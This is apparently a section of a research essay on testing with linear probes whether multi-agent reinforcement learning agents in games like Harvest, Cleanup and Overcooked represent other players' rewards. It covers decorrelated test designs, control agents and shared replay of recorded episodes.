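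The same supply of coins can lead to very different rewards. If both players take only their own colour, each earns an average of 0.5 per coin collected. If both ignore colour and each takes half the coins, each player's gains and losses average to zero. Guo and colleagues' results show a similar gap between trained agents. Under a common reward, agents collected about 164 coins of their own colour and the return was 164. Under individual rewards, they collected about 101 of their own colour and the return was 39. If these figures describe the same runs, the self-interested agents must also have taken about 62 coins of the wrong colour, so they collected about 163 coins in total but earned only about a quarter of the common-reward return.

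The supply of coins doesn't depend on how many are left nearby, either. In SocialJax, each empty tile produces a coin of each colour with probability 0.0005 per step, so Coins has no equivalent of Harvest's dead patches.

Some correlations remain between the players' rewards. When both players ignore colour, the correlation is −0.67 over all pickups, because a coin that rewards one player often penalises the other. Melting Pot's scripted partners can change this. One partner takes only coins of its own colour and another takes every coin, whatever the probed agent does. These two are more useful here than partners that retaliate, such as one that ignores colour for 100 steps after the agent takes a single coin of the partner's colour, because retaliation makes the partner's reward depend on the agent's recent behaviour again.

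Colour is also a cue in Coins, but a less convenient one. If the players swap colours between episodes, a red coin is good for the other player in half of the episodes and bad in the rest, so colour alone doesn't predict the effect on that player. The effect depends on whether the coin's colour matches the player's, and a self-interested agent has no direct reason to compute that for anyone, because every coin gives it a reward of 1.

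In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, which is closer to Harvest, payoffs differ by player. Eight of the sixteen players get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other. But berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. If players convert all 348 plants to red from an even split of three colours, each red plant ripens three times as fast, so the crop that suits one group best also becomes more plentiful. A player's colour on screen shows the colour it last planted, which may differ from the one it prefers.

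### Changing Harvest itself

To interpret a probe in Harvest, a researcher needs a test that stays close to Harvest. The changes below are proposals, because nobody appears to have used them to test a reward probe. Most have a partial precedent in an existing game.

**Visible payoff multipliers.** Each player wears a badge showing how much an apple pays it. The map and the growth rule stay the same. Let N be the number of apples a player eats and m its multiplier, drawn independently of N. Its reward is mN, and

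$$\mathrm{Cov}(mN, N) = E[m]\,\mathrm{Var}(N)$$

The covariance between reward and apples eaten is zero only if the multipliers average zero. Multipliers of 0 and 2 average 1, so reward and apples eaten remain correlated. The correlation is 0.41 if the standard deviation of the number of apples eaten is half its mean. Multipliers of −1 and +1 bring the correlation to zero, but some players then lose reward by eating.

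The badge is now a confound. With multipliers of −1 and +1 and the same spread in N, a probe can explain 80% of the variance in mN even if the network encodes only the badge. The colours in Coins suggest a better design, in which every player has a blue or yellow badge, all the apples on a map are either blue or yellow, and an apple gives a reward of 1 if it matches the eater's badge and 0 if it doesn't. Across all combinations, neither the badge nor the apple colour predicts reward by itself, so a linear probe can predict reward only if the network has combined them.

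One test environment holds regrowth fixed by putting a new apple in the same patch whenever a player eats one. Eating then leaves both the stock and the future supply unchanged, so a network can't predict others' rewards from damage to the patch. If players choose when to eat, though, a network can still predict a player's reward from the apples within that player's reach.

**Random resets of the stock** add or remove apples at random steps. This breaks the link between the stock and both elapsed time and what players have already eaten, so the resets are a good test for a probe of cumulative reward. They don't help test a probe of return-to-go, because changing the stock also changes what everyone can still earn.

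**Scripted co-players** follow programs, so one can stand among apples without eating while another eats steadily in a sparse area. Melting Pot already has suitable players for Clean Up. One group alternates between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating, starting with cleaning in one scenario and with eating in another. If a researcher pools the two scenarios, the step number should be a much weaker predictor of whether these players are eating. Their positions would still show it, since they can't clean from the orchard.

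In paired episodes, the researcher runs the same scene twice with the same apples, movements and random events, and changes only the others' badges. Any difference between the agent's hidden states then comes from the badges. The researcher doesn't need to search recorded play for close matches, because the simulator produces exact ones. The probed agent's actions must also be replayed, because a single different step could make the two runs diverge.

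### Eight combinations

These changes can be combined in one experiment. The agent first learns to play Harvest with coloured badges and apples, earning reward only for its own apples. The researcher then fits a probe to predict the other players' average reward over the next 50 steps. The probe is fitted on ordinary episodes, in which everybody's badge matches the apples, so each apple gives the usual reward of 1.

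The simulator interrupts an episode at a random step and sets the number of apples in the probed agent's view, and on the whole map, to few or many. Scripts then move every player for 50 steps, including the probed agent, whose network still receives observations. Each player eats one apple every ten steps, and the simulator replaces it immediately. Players whose badge matches the apples therefore earn 5 and the others earn 0, whether apples are scarce or plentiful.

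The stock, the agent's own match and the others' match each have two possible values, giving eight combinations. The researcher runs each scene in every combination, once with blue apples and once with yellow.

Suppose that in ordinary play the others' reward correlates at 0.9 with the stock and at 0.8 with the agent's own reward. Suppose also that the test's low and high levels are one standard deviation below and above the ordinary average. A *resource-tracker* is a network that encodes only the stock, an *own-reward-tracker* encodes only the agent's own reward, and a *welfare-tracker* encodes only the others' reward. The table gives the original probe's output for each network, without refitting.

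| Apples | Own reward | Others' reward | Resource-tracker | Own-reward-tracker | Welfare-tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | High | High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Many | High | Low | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Many | Low | High | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Many | Low | Low | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Few | High | High | −0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Few | High | Low | −0.9 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Few | Low | High | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Few | Low | Low | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1 |

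The three networks have the same sign in the first and last rows, which cover most situations in ordinary play, so they can be distinguished only in the middle rows. A refitted probe would output 0 in every row for the resource-tracker and the own-reward-tracker, because neither network has information about the others' reward in this design. Its output for the welfare-tracker wouldn't change.

The next table adds the earlier example of a network that encodes the stock exactly but the others' reward noisily. The two "effect" columns show how much the original probe's average output changes when the researcher switches the stock from few to many or the others' reward from low to high.

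| What the network encodes | R², ordinary play | R², transfer | Effect of stock | Effect of others' reward | R², refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock only | 0.81 | −0.81 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Others' reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stock exactly, others' reward noisily | 0.84 | −0.30 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The transfer R² of −0.30 indicates only that the original probe has failed. The effects show that its output does respond to the others' reward, but depends almost five times as strongly on the stock.

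The design also needs fewer episodes, because adjusting for the stock no longer reduces precision. If the stock and a network's welfare signal have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary play, it would take about 1,050 ordinary episodes to estimate the signal's weight as precisely as 200 balanced ones do.

When refitting the probe, the researcher should keep all versions of a scene together in either the training or the test data, and use enough different scenes that the probe can't memorise them.

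### When the test itself breaks the representation

A probe that tracks welfare in ordinary play might fail the transfer test here because the scenes are unfamiliar to the agent. It has never seen apples reappear instantly or walked a route it didn't choose. Its hidden state could move into a region where no probe fitted on ordinary play works.

Langosco and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity, since an agent that misses the coin may have the wrong goal or may just be playing badly. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. A probing study can make the same distinction by also probing for quantities that the test doesn't redefine, such as the number of apples in view or the distance to the nearest player. If those probes still work and the reward probe doesn't, the unfamiliarity of the test environment is a poor explanation for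 the failure. If all the probes fail, the test gives no evidence about others' rewards.

It also helps to introduce the changes in stages. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes generalisation to different rewards, observations or dynamics from generalisation to other trajectories within the same environment. Resetting the stock to a level that ordinary play could produce mostly tests the second kind. Mismatched badges are a harder test because they change the reward for eating an apple. A researcher who starts with resets, then adds scripted players and finally mismatched badges can see at which stage the control probes stop working.

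### When training creates the signal

Training the agent in the altered game can create the representation that the test was meant to find. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made agents pursue the coin far more reliably by randomising its position in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level went on to find coins placed anywhere. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, however, kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area in training. A small amount of exposure can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and it is difficult to predict which.

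Exposure to the test environment may change what an agent learns, even without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there, and it generalised correctly to the coin. Its algorithm was designed for that purpose, so an ordinary agent might not do the same. It is still safest to stop all training before the test begins. Refitting the probe is less of a concern because it doesn't change the network.

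The coloured version of Harvest can't avoid the problem completely, since the agent has to learn what a match means. Training rewards the agent only for its own matches, but if the other players are learning too, they will stop chasing apples that give them no reward, and the agent can use their badges to predict who will compete for food. A self-interested agent then has a reason to represent other players' payoffs. Finding such a representation would be interesting for coloured Harvest, but it would be little evidence about agents trained in the standard game. Using scripted co-players that eat apples regardless of their badges, in both training and testing, removes this reason.

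### When behaviour restores the correlation

Players can also restore the correlation between reward and apples eaten by adapting to their multipliers. With multipliers of −1 and +1, that correlation was zero. If players with −1 learn to stop eating, they earn nothing, while players with +1 still earn exactly what they eat. Reward then equals apples eaten for every player, so the correlation returns to 1.

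*Bad Habits* (2023) calls the general problem policy confounding, where an agent's own behaviour helps to produce spurious correlations in what it observes. For example, some agents in deterministic games choose their actions using information that merely correlates with their progress through the episode. In Harvest, if an agent always emptied the eastern patches first, its position would predict the stock, the time and everybody's remaining reward, even on a map with randomised payoffs.

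Scripts prevent this during the test but make the scenes less familiar. Letting the agent move freely keeps the scenes more familiar but doesn't prevent the problem. A reasonable compromise is to script the other players in every run and the probed agent in only half of them. The researcher should then measure the correlations in the recordings instead of relying on the design. For example, if the stock and the others' reward have a correlation of 0.3, a refitted probe can reach an R² of 0.09 on a network that encodes only apples, so only a higher score could be evidence that the network encodes anything more.

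## Which comparison agents show what a probe result means?

A decorrelated test environment shows what one network's probe responds to. To judge whether the score means much, a researcher also needs to compare it with scores from networks that shouldn't represent others' rewards and from networks that should. Nobody appears to have published a probe for other players' rewards in Harvest or Cleanup agents, so there are no existing scores to use. A search of one preprint archive in October 2026 found no such study, but it could easily have missed a thesis, a workshop paper or a study that uses different vocabulary.

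*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) is closest in its choice of game, since it studies the social dynamics of agents trained in Melting Pot's Clean Up. Those agents receive a small extra reward for cleaning, because they otherwise take much longer to learn to clean. That bonus would complicate a probe, since the cleaning that feeds the others would also raise an agent's own reward. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and suggest linear probes to track what each agent learns during training. The most useful evidence comes from other games, where researchers have probed for other agents' goals, speeds and future positions.

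### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, with a shared reward for covering all of them without collisions. Each agent observed 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and fitted a separate linear probe at each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark each agent would end up covering. Using separate probes meant that elapsed time couldn't improve the predictions.

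Probes of the first hidden layer identified the other agents' final landmarks 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes of the second hidden layer and the raw observation were less accurate, and probes of the network's output were close to chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the first layer makes information about others' goals more explicit.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes partly detect which landmark an agent starts nearest to. The probes beat chance from the first time step, before anyone had moved far, so part of their success must come from the starting layout, and an agent will often go to the nearest landmark. Finding that landmark means comparing distances, which a linear probe can't do from coordinates. Almost any layer of nonlinear units makes the comparison easier, and even one with random weights might help. The study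 compares the hidden layers with raw observations but doesn't report a probe on an untrained network, which would have tested this explanation.

Matiisen and colleagues did find and remove a different confound. With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, counting only episodes where the agents covered all three landmarks, they went to their favourites 74%, 75% and 99% of the time. A probe could therefore score 99% for the third agent by always giving the same answer. For their main probing results, Matiisen and colleagues used agents trained with a random ordering in each episode, which prevented fixed habits. The resulting score of 50% to 70% is much better evidence, even though a constant guess could score higher with the earlier agents.

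They also paired single agents with two "Sheldon" partners, each of which always goes to its own landmark, leaving one free. When the free landmark was the third agent's favourite, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes. With either of the other landmarks free, it did so in only 5% or 2%. The agent had apparently learned to go to its usual landmark rather than look for the free one. Agents trained with the random ordering did about equally well with Sheldons and with their usual partners.

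In Cleanup, the same players can end up always harvesting while the others always clean. A probe could then predict each player's reward from its identity alone. Changing which network plays which role between episodes would prevent this.

### The speed of a kitchen partner

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, probed for something closer to how well another player is doing. They used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two players cook and serve soup for a shared reward. The learning agent had a recurrent network. Its partner followed fixed policies for preparing ingredients and serving, with a separate speed for each job. The agent could decide which job the partner did, so it benefited from knowing what the partner was good at.

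The researchers compared this agent with two others, one trained with the same variety of partners but unable to influence them, and one trained with a single partner that never changed. They ran all three kinds with 46 partners in 5 kitchens, using 20 seeds for each combination, and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than one trained on random data. Accuracy then rose for all three, and was highest for the agent that could direct a variety of partners and lowest for the agent that couldn't influence them.

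Some of this rise probably came from visible progress in the kitchen. The probes' input was the hidden state averaged from the start of the episode to the current step. Suppose a hidden unit is active whenever the partner has just acted. Its average approaches 1/3 if the partner acts every three steps, and 1/4 if the partner acts every four. A probe can then read the partner's speed from the average even if the network retains nothing about earlier actions. Accuracy would also rise with time, because slow partners take longer to tell apart. Partners that act every three and every four steps differ by one action after 12 steps, but partners that act every nine and every eleven steps take about 50 steps to differ by one.

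The agent trained with a single partner roughly shows the size of this effect. It never needed to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, yet the probe's accuracy rose for it too. The varied-partner agent's lead over it is therefore better evidence of partner modelling than the rise itself. Even that lead is uncertain, because each probe used episodes played by its own agent. An agent that moves its partner between jobs sees both speeds, while an agent whose partner mostly does one job sees little of the other. The lead could come partly from what happened in their kitchens. A probe on running averages of visible events, such as the partner's moves and the soups delivered, would show how much the networks add beyond those events.

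The behavioural evidence is stronger because it shows that the agent knew something about its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered.

They also trained "blind" agents that couldn't see their partner. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. A blind agent can learn about its partner only through the partner's effects on its own experience and reward. A Harvest agent could likewise learn how much others eat from how fast the apples disappear, without representing the players who ate them.

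### Corridors and traffic

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a similar probe in a small grid where two agents walk to goals at the ends of three corridors. The probe predicted the partner's corridor from one agent's activations, and its macro F1 score rose from 0.344, about chance, to 0.903 by step five. By then the partner has usually moved towards its corridor, so its position largely reveals which one it will take. The post has no raw-observation baseline like the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. Adding the probe's direction to the network's activations did not change the agent's behaviour in the long run.

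The post's most useful warning is about parameter sharing, in which every agent uses the same network weights. The same network then chooses both an agent's corridor and its partner's, so a probe may pick up parts of the agent's own decision process that happen to fit the partner. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues train independent agents both with and without parameter sharing. Their main training curves use the shared version, but the version with separate networks is better for probing.

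*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving policies predict where nearby vehicles will be one to four seconds later. Some policies received one time step of input and others five, so the paper reported each probe's score minus the score of a probe on that policy's raw input. The Harvest comparison should also account for raw input, because some agents observe more than others. As with other baselines, it is safer to measure the gain from adding the activations to the raw input than to subtract one score from the other.

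Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the road at random. With no other vehicles left, the policies drove off the road more often, even though driving should have become easier. The policies had apparently been using other vehicles as cues to where the road goes. In Harvest, an agent might similarly represent other players because they gather where the apples are.

The average scores hid another weakness. The networks' gains over raw input were largest for simple movements such as driving straight. Before collisions, the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. A reward probe could likewise score well on average but fail at the few moments when apples are plentiful and the other players are earning nothing.

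### Agents that should fail

An *untrained network* has the same design as the agent under study but keeps its random starting weights. Although it has learned nothing about rewards, its probe will still score above zero, because random layers preserve much of their input and a random recurrent network retains some information about earlier views, which fades over time. That is probably why Li and colleagues' probes still worked to some extent on GPT-2 with reset weights. Only a score above the untrained network's could therefore be due to training.

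An *agent trained alone* has learned about apples, how they regrow and the rewards it can expect, but it has never met another player. If its probe predicts others' rewards as well as the probe of an agent trained in a group, knowledge of the resource is enough to explain the group agent's score. A lower score from the solitary agent is harder to interpret, because other players are unfamiliar to it and may disrupt its hidden state. Training it beside scripted players that walk around without eating would remove most of that unfamiliarity. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three players cooperate, so solitary training won't work unless the researcher slows the pollution or adds scripted cleaners.

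A *network without memory* should fail to predict a target that depends on history the present view doesn't show, such as others' cumulative reward. If it predicts that target well, it must be using something visible now, such as how few apples are left. The same network could legitimately predict return-to-go, which depends on the present state and what happens next. Matiisen and colleagues' agents had no memory and still carried information about where others would end up. The researcher must also probe the activations one step at a time, since averaging them across steps would supply the memory that the network lacks.

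Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used another control that would suit a probing study. Most of their agents receive an extra reward based on how others are doing. The control agent's extra reward depends only on its own earnings, so it changes the scale of the agent's reward during training but adds no information about the others. In Commons Harvest, groups of control agents scored highest among the learners on a welfare measure that combines total reward with equality, and their poorest members earned more than the poorest members of the other learners' groups. A good group outcome is therefore not evidence that the members track each other's rewards.

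### Agents that see everyone's rewards

If every probe fails, the researcher can't tell whether the networks lack the information or the method can't find it. At least one agent should therefore be very likely to pass. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues are good candidates, because they observe every player's smoothed reward at each step and lose reward when those numbers are unequal. Agent i learns to maximise

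$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

where r is its own reward, e is a player's smoothed reward and N is the number of players. The weight α penalises being behind others and β penalises being ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 2 and the other four players have 4, 3, 1 and 0. The gaps above it add up to 3, for a penalty of 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. The gaps below it also add up to 3, but their penalty is only 0.04. If the leading player eats one more apple, the agent's penalty grows by 1.25, more than the reward of 1 for eating an apple.

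An agent averse to earning less than others has good reason to track their rewards, but it doesn't aim to increase them. Hughes and colleagues found that such agents sustain cooperation by punishing others, and that in Harvest, one among five was enough to improve the group's results. A successful probe on this agent would show that it represents others' rewards, but not that it cares about their welfare.

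The probe might also succeed just because others' smoothed rewards are among the agent's inputs, which even an untrained network would probably carry into its hidden state. One control is an untrained network with the same inputs. Another is a trained agent that receives the same inputs but has α and β set to zero, so that the smoothed rewards don't directly affect its own reward. If the probe scores equally well on all three networks, it has shown only that the hidden state retains the input.

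A probe for others' rewards can also fail, because the utility depends only on the gaps between players. Suppose an agent's own smoothed reward and the others' average have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. If a network encodes only the difference between them, a probe for the others' average can reach an R² of (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.10. If the network encodes only the agent's own reward, the probe can reach 0.64. Ranking by raw score would therefore put the network that encodes the gap far below the one that ignores others' rewards. Probing for the gap as well as for others' rewards avoids this mistake.

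A more direct positive control is an agent trained to predict others' rewards with an extra output. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) describes similar agents for Cleanup and Harvest. Each has an extra branch that models the other agents, attached to the layers that process its view, and earns a bonus for influencing others it can see. The original agent is an uncertain case, because it could predict what others do without predicting what they earn. If the branch predicted others' rewards and its errors also trained the shared layers, the network would have to represent whatever its view reveals about those rewards. A probe's failure on this modified agent would suggest a fault in the probe or the data.

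### Others' rewards in training but not in view

Several kinds of agent learn from others' rewards without observing them. In *reward exchange*, each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. As Guo and colleagues give it, the utility is

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Agents are purely self-interested at s = 1 and have a common reward at s = 1/n, where an apple is worth the same to an agent whoever eats it. Between these values, a researcher can choose how much another player's apple is worth relative to the agent's own. In a seven-player game, it is worth 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 as much when s is 0.40, 0.25 or 0.18, respectively. This gives a graded series of agents that differ only in how much others' rewards matter. A steady rise in the probe's gain over the resource along the series is better evidence than one difference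 between two agents.

The agent at the common-reward end of the series may break the pattern. It gets the same reward whoever eats an apple, so it can estimate its future reward from the total food supply and ignore how the food is shared. It may therefore track the food supply even more closely than a self-interested agent does, and score high on a probe for the group's average reward for that reason. A probe for the difference between two players' rewards would be a better test, and this agent could do worse on it than agents with a smaller stake in others' rewards.

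*Social value orientation* gives an agent a preferred balance between its own reward and the others' average. In Guo and colleagues' version,

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\bigr|, \qquad \theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where the others' average reward is written with a bar, w is the strength of the preference and the target angle runs from 0° to 90°. The angle depends only on a ratio. If the agent has 2 and the others average 2, it is 45°, and it is still 45° if they all have 20. A network could track the angle perfectly without representing how much anybody earns.

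Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a different rule. They add α(cos φ · own reward + sin φ · others' average) to the agent's reward, using smoothed rewards in both places. For their self-scaling control, they set φ = 0, which removes the others' rewards from the sum. In Guo and colleagues' rule, a target of 0° has nearly the opposite effect, because the agent loses utility whenever the others earn more relative to itself. "Individualistic" agents under Guo and colleagues' rule therefore have a reason to track others' rewards and keep them low, which they don't have under Mohamed and colleagues' rule. Anyone who compares agents by their angle has to state which rule they used.

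### Estimating others' rewards from one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents can learn to cooperate without access to others' rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward from its current observation, its action and its next observation. During training, it also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and it applies its reward model to them to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in formulas such as inequity aversion.

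In Commons Harvest, the reward model is almost a probe, because it is a small network that reads the features the agent's policy has already learned, and fitting it doesn't change those features. But its input is the scene from the other player's position. Accurate predictions would therefore show that the features contain information about the reward of whichever player is at the centre of the view, but not that the agent represents another player's reward from its own position.

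Even this easier task was difficult, and the estimates were weakest in Commons Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which had never fitted the features to recognise rewards, and partly to the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam, which dominated what the model learned. If an agent's own rewards are hard to read from its features, a probe for others' rewards may fail for the same reason. A researcher should therefore probe for the agent's own current reward first.

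These agents come in two versions that should give different probe results. One adds the social estimate to the reward, so the part of the network that predicts future reward has to predict how others will do. That part shares its first layers with the part that chooses actions, so training pushes the shared layers to encode information about others. The other version leaves the reward and its prediction unchanged and uses the estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. Training puts less pressure on this version to represent others' rewards, although it may behave more cooperatively. In Commons Harvest, its benevolent form collected 416 apples per episode, about twice as many as self-interested agents.

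The estimates also depend on what the agent values. In one Clean Up experiment, an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. An agent that values apples at 1 then underestimates by half the reward of an agent that values them at 2. On ordinary data, a probe can't distinguish an estimate based on the agent's own values from the other player's true reward, but payoffs that vary between players would separate the two.

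The table gives the expected result for each kind of agent on data where the resource no longer predicts others' rewards. "True-reward inequity-averse" agents are Mohamed and colleagues' version of Hughes and colleagues' agents. Others' true rewards affect these agents' training, but their policies don't receive those rewards as input.

| Agent | Others' rewards observed | Others' rewards used in training | Expected result |
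|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | No | Only what survives from the input |
| Trained alone | No | No | Fail |
| Without memory | No | No | Fail on cumulative reward |
| Self-scaling control | No | No | Same as self-interested |
| Self-interested | No | No | Unknown |
| Common reward | No | Only the total | Uncertain, and weak at telling players apart |
| Reward exchange | No | Yes | Rises with the others' share |
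| Social value orientation, Guo and colleagues | No | As a ratio | Better on the ratio than on the amounts |
| Self-referenced | No | As estimates | Better if the estimates enter the reward |
| True-reward inequity-averse | No | Yes | Likely pass, within its view |
| Inequity-averse, Hughes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Pass on smoothed reward |
| Extra output for others' rewards | No | As a prediction target | Pass, within its view |

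### The same episodes for every agent

If each agent supplies its own episodes, a difference between two probe scores may come from the games rather than the networks. Mohamed and colleagues' results for Commons Harvest, with seven agents per group, show how much the games can differ.

| Agents | Group's reward per episode | Average step at which apples are eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 211 | 46 |
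| Self-scaling control | 302 | 108 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 349 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 88 |

The self-interested agents eat almost everything early in a 1,000-step episode, so a probe can do well on their data by detecting that the map is bare. The inequity-averse agents end up firing at each other. Only fines from the beam can bring a group's total so far below zero, so a probe's R² would mostly measure how well it predicts those fines. The average varies enormously between training runs, so some groups probably fire far more than others. Behaviour also changes during training. Wu and Silva describe groups that first overharvest and later drive rivals out, so even two checkpoints of the same agent produce different data.

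Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks, one from a greedy group and one from a restrained group, encode only the apple stock. If the stock's correlation with others' rewards is 0.9 in the greedy group and 0.3 in the restrained one, the probes score 0.81 and 0.09. The greedy agent would seem to represent others' welfare far better, although neither network represents it.

The remedy is to show every network the same recorded games:

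1. Record episodes from several populations and save the full state of the map at every step.
2. Choose one player's position in each episode, and generate what each comparison agent would have seen from there.
3. Reset the network's memory, feed it these views in order and save its hidden states. Ignore the actions it proposes.
4. Fit and test every network's probe on the same episodes, split in the same way.

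The comparison agents need the same field of view as the probed agent. In Mohamed and colleagues' main experiments, each agent sees the whole map, so only their partial-view agents, which see 15 by 15 cells, suit a comparison with the usual version of the game. Agents that observe smoothed rewards need those values recalculated from the recording. The recurrent agents in the partial-view experiments also receive their previous action and reward as inputs. These must come from the recording too, because otherwise the action given to the network would not match the consequences in its observations.

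During replay, a recurrent network's memory builds up over a game it wouldn't have played, perhaps one in which it walks past apples it would normally eat. After a few hundred steps, its hidden state may be unlike any that occurred in training. A researcher can look for signs of this by measuring how often the network's preferred action matches the recorded one, and by checking whether probes for simple quantities such as apples in view still work. Replaying an agent's own episodes tests the replay procedure itself, because the hidden states should match those from the original game.

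Return-to-go needs extra care because it depends on how the group behaves later. With 40 apples on the map, a greedy group may collect those 40 and nothing more, while a restrained group could collect several times as many from the same position. A network that has learned to forecast rewards for its own group will therefore be wrong about a recording of the other group, however well it represents others' prospects. Current and smoothed reward don't depend on later events, so they are safer targets for replay. For return-to-go, the researcher can restart the simulator from recorded states with the probed agent's own group in control, and use others' average reward over many continuations as the target.

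Each kind of agent also needs several training runs. Suppose that on the same recordings the average R² is 0.35 for untrained networks, 0.62 for agents trained alone, 0.64 for self-interested agents and 0.85 for agents with the extra output. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 and there are five runs of each kind, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The self-interested agents' lead of 0.02 over agents trained alone could then easily be chance. The score of 0.85 shows that the method can detect more information about other agents' welfare when a network contains it.
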